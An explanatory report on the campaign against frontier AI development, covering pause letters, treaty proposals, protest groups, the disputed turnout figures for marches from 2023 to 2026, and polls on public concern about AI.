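# Public opposition to frontier AI development: protests, pause campaigns and why turnouts are small

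## Who opposes frontier AI development, and what they ask for

Since 2023 a loose collection of campaign groups, researchers and public figures has called for a halt to building more powerful AI systems. They oppose frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Opponents sign open letters, lobby legislators and march on company offices, mostly in San Francisco and London. Turnout at the marches has ranged from a few people to a few hundred, although polls show much wider unease.

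### The open letters

The best-known early appeal was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. It came out on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a pause, meaning a halt to training AI systems more capable than today's until developers or governments have met stated safety or legal conditions. If the companies would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Campaigners use "pause" and "moratorium" loosely, but a moratorium in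 this sense is a halt that a government orders, whereas a company can pause voluntarily.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter asked for a narrower pause than much of the reaction to it suggested. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect most AI research or any product already on the market. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, since most researchers treat computation as a good proxy for how powerful a model will be.

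No company paused development in response to the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter. Six months later, Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. The institute called for regulation at the same time.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce the risk of human extinction by AI, as with threats like nuclear war and pandemics. The risk here is that advanced AI could escape human control and cause the death of all humans. The signatories named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of computing's Turing Award, and the heads of the three companies that campaigners now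 march against most often: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. The statement contained no demand, so an executive could sign it and continue training larger models. It has since been used mainly as an admission of the risk by company leaders. PauseAI, a protest group, cited the three executives' signatures in a press release about its London march of February 2026.

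On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports going ahead. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The institute reports 71,390 signatures on the statement's page and 134,015 in its list of open letters, probably because the totals are from different dates.

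Signatories disagree about what the statement asks for. One, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Russell, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and likened it to an ordinary safety requirement. Both readings fit the text, which calls for prohibiting one kind of system with no end date but states the conditions for lifting the prohibition.

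By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had made a similar appeal by signing "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that asks Washington to back an international framework capable of slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked for the means to slow down, a weaker request than a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that a large part of the request concerned tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

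### Treaties and conditional pauses

Most of what campaigners have asked for since 2023 follows from Tegmark's explanation for that year's failure, which was that no company will stop while its rivals carry on. In its October proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls on all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval before training or releasing a large model. The restriction would cover any general system with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or expected abilities beyond those of GPT-4. Inspectors would track chips, monitor energy use and visit data centres and chip factories. If nobody ever learns to make such systems safe, PauseAI would never allow them. Read literally, the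 proposal would now stop the training even of systems well behind the frontier, because companies have been selling models stronger than GPT-4 for years.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a draft treaty under which governments would agree not to develop AI systems beyond a fixed limit on computing power, the "Moratorium Threshold". A separate "Danger Threshold" would require them to regulate. The draft takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

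A conditional pause is a company's promise to stop frontier development if every other leading developer verifiably stops too. Companies can make this promise without waiting for governments to negotiate. Stop the AI Race, a San Francisco campaign, has a single demand, that the head of each major laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory in the world "credibly does the same". The novelist Robin Sloan joined its march in July 2026. He wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but came because the demand "could conceivably be met".

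Some executives have come close to meeting this demand. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis about a collective pause and he answered "I think so", as the Financial Express recounts in *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026). The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, has since written, in a passage that Sloan quotes, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so. It added that systems for checking must exist first. But the march of March 2026 came after Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy, as Trazzi, the organiser, wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026). A conditional promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals accept the same terms, so it is easy to give and changes very little by itself.

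### The campaign groups

| Group | Founded | Country | Demand | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | May 2023 | Netherlands; active in more than 14 countries | Global pause by treaty, until developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control | Legal protests, public information, meetings with policymakers |
| PauseAI UK | National branch, active by 2025 | United Kingdom | Company heads to back a pause in public, as a first step towards binding international rules | Marches on company offices |
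| ControlAI | 2023 | United Kingdom | Prohibition on superintelligence | Briefing legislators, public campaigns |
| Stop AI | 2024 | United States | Ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) | Protests and blockades at company offices |
| Stop the AI Race | First march in March 2026 | United States | Conditional pause | Marches on company offices |
| Pull the Plug | New in early 2026 | United Kingdom | Regulation and democratic oversight of AI already in use | Marches, public assemblies |
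| Irreplaceable | August 2026 | United States | "Freeze AI Now" and federal legislation | Petition, national walkout |

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, paused his job as a chief executive to found PauseAI. The group forbids its members any illegal activity, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Members of Stop AI have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of them. Both groups reject violence. After the attack on Altman in April 2026, Stop AI said the accused man had once asked on its public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and was told firmly that it would. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Fortune (2026) that she thought nonviolent organising was all the more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

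Irreplaceable has different origins from the other groups. Its founders are climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, KQED reported in *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). For its first national action, a walkout on 20 October 2026, it organised rallies in US cities and on college campuses. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists partners including the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United, which already had members and causes before frontier AI became a political issue. It also lists Stop the AI Race.

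### Extinction, present harms and corporate power

People on the same march may want quite different things. Those who fear extinction worry about systems that nobody has built yet. *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, a Yeni Şafak report on a PauseAI UK demonstration later in 2026, quotes marchers who spoke of a "risk of human extinction". One wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training larger systems. He admitted that his worry sounded like science fiction, and he distinguished it from present problems such as cyber security, which he also thought important.

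Others object to what AI is doing now. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the call for a London march on 5 December 2026, lists the theft of copyrighted work, mass misinformation, surveillance, pressure on public services and damage to the environment. The call does not mention extinction. Its organisers argue that these harms most affect groups that are already badly off. In San Francisco in July 2026, marchers brought up job losses and rising rents.

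Some opponents object to corporations deciding how AI develops, and they can do so without a firm view of how dangerous the technology is. Irreplaceable wants "the people", rather than the heads of technology companies, to determine the future of AI. Protesters at its San Francisco rally carried signs reading "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

All of these complaints were already in the letter of March 2023, which included successive questions about propaganda, automated jobs and loss of control, and opposed leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They are easier to combine on a placard than in a policy. Stop the AI Race would halt the training of larger models, including Chinese ones, but leave existing systems in use, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Pull the Plug objects to those existing systems.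 An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator would gain little from such a pause, and a rule requiring payment for the use of her work would do little to prevent a loss of control.

### The case for a pause and the case against

The case for a pause begins with what developers concede: the heads of three leading companies have ranked the danger alongside nuclear war, and the builders of large models cannot reliably explain or predict what those models do. Losing control of a system more capable than its makers could be irreversible, whereas a pause can end once researchers know more. People could also keep using existing models during a pause, and Sloan cites Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for the view that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing them. If every company stopped together, none would fall behind, and the competitive pressure that Tegmark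 blamed in 2023 would ease. Scientists have paused research before. They halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference and then resumed, and biotechnology made great progress afterwards.

Critics of a pause argue that it would certainly delay the benefits of better systems for medicine, science and the economy, and might not make people safer. The danger may be overstated. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%, and such figures come from surveys of opinion about something nobody has observed. Rivals might also carry on. "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" asked the economist Christian Catalini in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Verifying a pause is already hard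 and will get harder, since PauseAI itself expects the cost of training to fall until a dangerous system might need only consumer hardware. A pause could even backfire. The AI researcher Nora Belrose has warned of an "overhang", in which chips keep improving during the halt and capabilities jump when it ends, and other critics argue that safety researchers need strong models to study. PauseAI replies that it would also restrict hardware improvements and would approve certain training runs.

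The objection about rivals carries the most weight of these, because a pause that only some developers observe has most of the drawbacks of a full pause and few of its benefits. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to examine when this objection holds. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing brings a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, while pausing is safe but slow. The outcome depends partly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. If it would be relatively mild and the two states are almost level, both race, even if they expect it to end badly. If it would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, both can prefer a joint pause while neither dares to go first. A treaty or a conditional pause could then get them to stop, provided that each can check on the other. Under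 other conditions, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues judge the room for a moratorium to be limited at present, but growing as more governments and citizens come to fear a loss of control. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, and the 15% rests on expert surveys. Even so, the model narrows the disagreement, because stopping would be in governments' own interest if they came to believe what the marchers who fear extinction believe.

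## How many people have come to the protests, 2023 to 2026

The largest marches against frontier AI development have drawn between 200 and 400 people, by the more credible estimates, and most protests have drawn far fewer. At one of the first, in May 2023, a handful of people stood outside a Sam Altman talk in London to object to OpenAI's plan to build artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that PauseAI brought a few dozen people to Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* explains that they were protesting specifically against Google's release of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without honouring earlier commitments.

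Turnout reached the hundreds in 2026, first at a march in London and then at one in San Francisco. Nobody took a careful headcount at either, so the figures depend on who made the estimate and when.

### London, 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK organised the London march with Pull the Plug and some smaller groups. Their sign-up form, *March Against The Machines* (2026), invited people to meet outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road at noon on a Saturday. It promised free food and a discussion in a Bloomsbury church afterwards.

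Evans (2026) describes an anti-AI march in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column for The Spectator. After a short rally, the marchers walked downhill in a bus lane, with a bus crawling behind them, and turned up York Way. They stopped for speeches outside Meta, where six security guards had lined up across the entrance, then went on to Google DeepMind and Google. They chanted "It's not too late to regulate" and "If they build Big AI, every one of us will die".

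PauseAI came to demand a pause, but many of the speeches were about other issues. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that people with very different worries had all concluded that companies should slow down. His colleague Irina Tavera compared AI to nuclear weapons and argued that states can choose to cooperate. Rachael Kent, a King's College London lecturer who had won a class action against Apple, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Another speaker warned that automation would increase the use of fossil fuels and nuclear power, and Evans heard the crowd boo the mention of both.

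The marchers were just as varied. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe, but the speed of progress had alarmed him. Many people brought up the water and electricity that data centres use. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had dominated the week's AI news, but the marchers the reporter asked about it had not been following it, so the organisers had evidently reached people outside the small group who follow AI policy.

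Opinions afterwards were mixed. A media volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion wrote warmly of the day in the UK branch's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). She recalled a passing lawyer who asked what the marchers wanted, then admitted that AI sometimes drafted documents better than he did. Another attendee, in *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, disliked the speeches. He thought warnings about superhuman AI hyped the technology and were a poor basis for a popular front. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Transformer that the march would be "tiny compared to what comes next".

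### Why the counts differ

Estimates for that afternoon range from 100 to "thousands". Evans put the opening rally at 100 people. MIT Technology Review's reporter thought a couple of hundred had come, and PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300. Transformer estimated about 300 at the peak and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion in the church. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that she had marched with thousands.

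Most people who estimate a standing crowd use a method from the 1960s. Herbert Jacobs, who taught journalism at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of student demonstrations by dividing the area the crowd covered by the space each person took up, about ten square feet in a loose crowd and four and a half in a tightly packed one. Misjudging the density can more than double the estimate. A loose crowd covering 3,000 square feet would contain about 300 people, but an observer who mistook it for a tightly packed one would report nearly 670.

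That method does not suit a moving march, which spreads out and bunches up. An observer can instead stand at a fixed point, count how many people pass in a minute and multiply by the number of minutes the march takes to go by. This misses anyone who joins after that point or leaves before it, so researchers sometimes put a second observer later on the route. One person with a clicker on a narrow street could count everyone in a march of a few hundred, but reporters seldom do this. Neither PauseAI nor Transformer explained how it arrived at 300.

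Some of the disagreement comes from counting at different times. Counts of 100 at the first rally, 300 at the peak and 500 over the whole day could all be correct, since people arrive late and some may come only for the discussion. Organisers also have a motive to count high, because they want to show momentum, while a columnist who finds the marchers ridiculous has no reason to look for latecomers. Reporters protect themselves by writing "dozens" or "hundreds", which are hard to prove wrong but cover a wide range.

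The best-supported figure for the march itself is about 300 people at the peak, although MIT Technology Review's lower estimate also came from someone who was there. The figure of "thousands" is almost certainly wrong, because even the organisers, who had reason to publish a high number, claimed no more than 500.

### San Francisco, March and July 2026

Three weeks after the London march, on Saturday 21 March, Stop the AI Race led its first march in San Francisco, from Anthropic's headquarters to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi, its organiser, said nearly 200 people took part. Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, gave the same number a day later, so both figures may well come from the same source. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, a local television report, put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens".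 In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, one of the speakers recalled about 50 marchers relaxing in a park afterwards and mentioned another hundred or so, which suggests a total of about 150.

His impression was that most of those marchers thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone. Despite the leaflets and promotion, almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going. He compared it to getting people to see your band at a bar, where at first the audience is your friends and their friends.

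Stop The AI Race wrote on its event page that it was "going bigger this time" for the second march, on Saturday 11 July. According to rf-news' *San Francisco*, a German report, a wider coalition backed the march, including PauseAI, Stop AI and QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using AI tools. In *You should come to the AI protest*, one supporter urged employees of AI companies to march, even on their own employers. He argued that, unlike the nurses, artists and climate advocates who would be there, they could say that they were building these systems and still wanted to slow down.

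The crowd gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, then crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge on the way to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, behind a banner that read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE". Hunter (2026) photographed the march for *Photos*, a report on the local news site Mission Local. rf-news reported that the police, who had arrested protesters at OpenAI before, closed streets for the marchers. Other signs read "Survival over profits", "Stop slop" and "In a race off a cliff no one wins". There was a marching band, and Trazzi led chants with expletives aimed at Altman and Amodei. Diners and people on balconies filmed the march.

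The Hindustan Times, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that students, AI professionals and longtime residents took part. One participant, Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher on a fellowship that trains people for work in AI safety, doubted that demonstrations would be enough on their own but thought they might encourage people to contact their elected representatives. Sloan found the event "better than I expected" and the mood "goofy and polite".

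Hunter Glenn had lost his job as a copywriter soon after his company began using AI tools. In *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026), he told the Los Angeles Times that the threat to jobs was real but that he worried more about civilisation. Later in July he was back outside Anthropic, where Stop the AI Race planned to protest every day until the company met its demands. By September he was one of the group's organisers. Marches can evidently deepen some attendees' commitment even when they attract few new people.

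Hunter and the Los Angeles Times both reported "hundreds" of marchers in July. The Chronicle reported over 200, and Sloan put the crowd in the "low hundreds". The two highest estimates came from outlets further away. Rf-news reported about 350 and the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, about 400, but neither said who had counted. The local reports are more reliable because their writers or photographers were there, but they are too vague to rule out the higher figures. The evidence therefore only narrows the turnout to between 200 and 400.

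### Autumn 2026

Later protests in San Francisco were much smaller, although several alarming incidents involving AI agents had made the news over the summer. On Thursday 17 September, Stop the AI Race marched again from OpenAI to Anthropic, this time continuing to City Hall, where it asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. About two dozen people gathered that morning, according to the local television report *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). Africanews reported "dozens" in *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The group had chosen the date to coincide with Dreamforce, a technology conference with about 43,000 attendees, where Altman and Amodei were speaking.

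Irreplaceable's walkout on Tuesday 20 October took place in far more locations. KQED reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, and UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24, gives a similar number. But KQED found only about two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers expected students from at least seven universities to leave class and gather outside the Massachusetts State House. There is no national total. If every location had matched San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part, more than in any single march, but San Francisco may not have been typical.

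On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market. The Arabic-language outlet El Badil (2026) reported about 30 protesters outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York, where police arrested several, and roughly three times as many outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A representative of the group Ban RSI asked for a worldwide ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities. Others were protesting about surveillance cameras, immigration enforcement and war. Two days later PauseAI UK marched in London again, and Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds" of people.

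| Date | Place | Organiser | Target | Demand | Turnout and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | London | Individual campaigners | Talk by Sam Altman | Stop the race to artificial general intelligence | A handful; no formal count |
| June 2025 | London | PauseAI | Google DeepMind | Honour safety commitments | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| 28 Feb 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Google | Company heads to back a pause; regulation | More than 300 (PauseAI); about 300 at peak (Transformer); a couple of hundred (MIT Technology Review) |
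| 21 Mar 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Conditional pause | Nearly 200 (Trazzi; Dada); dozens (Campbell) |
| 11 Jul 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Conditional pause | Hundreds (Hunter); over 200 (San Francisco Chronicle); about 350 (rf-news); about 400 (Financial Express) |
| 17 Sep 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | Pause, treaty, local state of emergency | About two dozen (Torrez); dozens (Africanews) |
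| 20 Oct 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | OpenAI in San Francisco; state house in Boston | Freeze and federal legislation | About two dozen in San Francisco (KQED); no national total |
| 19 Nov 2026 | New York and San Francisco | Several groups, including Ban RSI | Nasdaq; Anthropic | Tighter regulation; ban on recursive self-improvement | About 30 in New York, about 90 in San Francisco (El Badil) |
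| 21 Nov 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | AI companies in general | Pause and tighter regulation | Hundreds (Yeni Şafak) |

No turnout figures are available for the march in San Francisco and other cities on 14 November 2026, or for the London march that Pull the Plug announced for 5 December.

### Are the protests growing?

Protests in 2026 were clearly larger than those of 2023 and 2025. "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last," Miller said in PauseAI's press release in February. That was a fair description of London at the time. Turnout there had risen from a few dozen to about 300 in eight months, more than a sevenfold increase if "a few dozen" means about 40. Part of the increase came from joining forces with Pull the Plug, which a group can do only a limited number of times. If turnout had kept multiplying at the same rate, London would have had more than 2,500 marchers by 21 November.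 Yeni Şafak reported "hundreds", which is well short of that and too vague to establish whether the November march was larger or smaller than February's.

In San Francisco, more people probably marched in July than in March, but how many more is unclear. If 150 to 200 people came in March and 200 to 400 in July, turnout could have stayed level or more than doubled. It then fell to a couple of dozen in September and October.

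The drop in turnout may have had more to do with the day of the week than with enthusiasm. All four marches that drew more than a hundred people took place on a Saturday, while the smaller protests of September, October and November were on weekdays, when most people have to work or study. In at least one exception, hundreds of people rallied on a Thursday that autumn outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The organisers, the amount of preparation and the breadth of the coalition also varied between events, and there are too few events to separate these influences.

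The trend might also look different if the count included a wider range of protests. Organisers or reporters called the February march the largest ever about AI, and called both the March and July events the largest AI protests in American history. These claims depend on leaving out protests about related matters, such as data centres. The speaker who wrote about the March event noted that data centre protests might well have been larger. On the weekend of the London march alone, the campaign group Global Action Plan coordinated several of them around Britain.

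### Small compared with what?

All of these marches were tiny compared with the biggest political demonstrations. On 18 October 2025, 50,000 people in San Francisco joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump, according to Peoples Dispatch's *7 million took to the streets across United States for “No Kings”* (2025). Peoples Dispatch is sympathetic to the protesters and gives no source for the San Francisco figure. Even half that number would be more than 60 times the highest estimate for the AI march in July.

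Turnout was also small as a share of the population. London has about nine million residents, so a march of 300 amounts to one person in 30,000. San Francisco's July march amounted to between one in 38,000 and one in 19,000 of the more than 7.5 million people in the San Francisco Bay Area, a range that includes London's rate. Measured against only the city's population of a little over 800,000, the turnout was between one in 4,000 and one in 2,000. A higher rate than London's might be expected in the city where the companies are based, but the city-only figure exaggerates the difference because people also travel to marches from the suburbs and neighbouring cities.

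Most protests on any subject are small, however. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman started in 2017, gathers reports of protests across the United States and records low and high estimates of their size. Most of the events with a known size drew dozens or hundreds of people. Days like "No Kings" are rare, and people remember them best because they are so large. By this standard, 300 people is a respectable turnout for a local protest.

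The marches were also not small relative to the groups behind them. Pull the Plug had only about 300 members even in autumn 2026. The turnout is surprising because so many people share some of the marchers' worries. As the July march passed San Francisco's baseball stadium during a game, Sloan thought that most of the fans inside probably agreed with the protesters more than with the AI companies.

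## Public concern, low priority and the step from agreement to action

Most of the baseball fans Sloan passed on the July march would probably tell a pollster that AI worries them. But polls can measure at least four things: whether people believe a risk is real, whether they support a policy against it, how high they rank it among their concerns, and whether they would act on it. Someone can believe that AI might escape human control, support a law to prevent it, and still worry more about the rent. Felix de Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause was already "broadly popular" with Americans and that his group's job was to turn that popularity into action.

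### Concern and support for regulation

Americans are more worried about AI than they were five years ago. In a Pew Research Center survey of 22–28 June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, TechSpot (2026) reported. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. Because the question is about daily life, concerned respondents may have been thinking of job losses or deepfakes rather than extinction.

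Gallup asks Americans whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Another 52% in 2026 thought the harm and the good were about equal. Opinion moved most among adults under 30, with the share who said more harm rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

British opinion is similar. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports a December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults by the research firms Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, for which YouGov collected the data. Of those surveyed, 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Most (65%) said AI development was moving too fast, and 2% said it was too slow.

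Questions about extinction are more sensitive to wording. A YouGov poll from mid-2025 found 43% of Americans worried that AI could contribute to human extinction, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. In an earlier poll, YouGov tried not to imply that the danger was real. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and asked how likely each was, then asked only those who had not called extinction by AI "impossible" how concerned they were. It also avoided mentioning a pause beforehand, since that might have made respondents think worse of AI.

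Support for regulation is higher than any of these measures of worry. In the December 2025 survey, 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. The report on that survey also cites figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that show support for regulation rising from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25. But according to Transformer, the 72% said that laws and regulation would make them feel more comfortable with AI, which people could say without much wanting a new law.

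None of these results measures support for a pause. The closest is another Ada Lovelace Institute poll from late 2025, in which 89% said safety should take priority over speed, even if that meant slowing development. In the United States, *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, based on a survey of about 5,600 adults in early 2025, estimated that more than two-thirds would favour statements about AI's risks over one calling for faster development. People who give such answers might back a pause, or they might be satisfied with mandatory safety tests.

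Claims conflict over whether fear of losing control of AI has held steady at around 60% or fallen from 67% to 36%. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a preprint by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), makes the first claim. It cites a 2023 British government survey and a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of the team work, which covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The two surveys sampled different populations, so their similar percentages cannot establish that opinion stayed the same. The fall from 67% to 36% would mean little unless both figures came from the same question put to comparable samples.

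Surveys that repeat their questions show no sign of such a collapse, and general worry about AI is at least as high as in 2023. The Pulse surveys found Americans more worried in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, Pew's figure has risen since 2021, and Gallup's is about where it was in 2023. But all three ask about AI in general, and there is no reliable trend for fear of losing control, which could have moved differently.

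### How high people rank AI

Despite public concern about AI, the issue has low salience, meaning that people rank it below other concerns. Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February 2026, 29% named the government or political leadership, 20% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 8% inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026). In Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, the leading answers were the economy, work, governance and safety. Respondents to the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

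Questions like these probably understate some worries about AI. A translator who fears that software will take her job may well answer "unemployment" or "the economy". In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% feared that it would put too many people out of work permanently. The British report argues that people encounter AI in prices, hiring tools and medical appointments without necessarily calling it AI. Answers that name other issues could therefore hide a good deal of concern about AI and jobs, but they are unlikely to hide much concern about extinction, which does not fit under any of the usual headings.

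People also worry more about society than about themselves. *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while they were almost evenly split on its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% worried more for themselves. People may be troubled by a danger to society in general and still give priority to the problems they face every day.

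In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party leaders' Facebook posts or party programmes in the United States, Germany and Italy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters rank an issue highly, elites and institutions decide policy with little public pressure. High support in polls may therefore have little effect on policy, because a politician who ignores AI stands to lose few votes over it.

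### Do people stay away because they doubt the risk?

The simplest explanation for small protests is that most people think extinction unlikely. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the idea plausible only after somebody mentions it, or worry about looking silly if they raise it themselves.

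People can leave AI out of their top three concerns and still think it could be dangerous. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Those who gave the higher figures probably did not mean them literally, because few people have practice in estimating the odds of something unprecedented. An answer of 15% may be a way of saying "unlikely, but who knows". If half of Americans really thought the risk was that high, AI would hardly rank so low among their concerns.

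Other surveys also suggest that people fear some AI disasters without expecting them. In December 2025, British respondents were highly concerned about AI's connection with biological weapons and nuclear control, but thought these dangers less likely than losing privacy or low-paid jobs. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. Of those who rated AI's risks to society as high, 17% gave control over the technology as a reason, according to a summary by New Space Economy (2025).

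Doubt therefore reduces the number of possible marchers, but that number is still far larger than the turnout. If 9% of London's nine million or so residents would name AI among the likeliest causes of extinction, that is about 800,000 people, including more than half a million adults. About 300 people marched there in February 2026. Disbelief can explain why most Londoners stayed at home, but it doesn't explain the absence of almost all those who took the danger seriously.

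People might also stay away because they like what AI does for them. In the December 2025 survey, 31% of British adults who had used AI were excited about it, compared with 11% of those who had not. But enthusiasts may be quicker to try new tools, so their excitement may not come from using AI. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that frequent users in the United States were very positive but few in number, while two-thirds of respondents did not trust AI to be safe.

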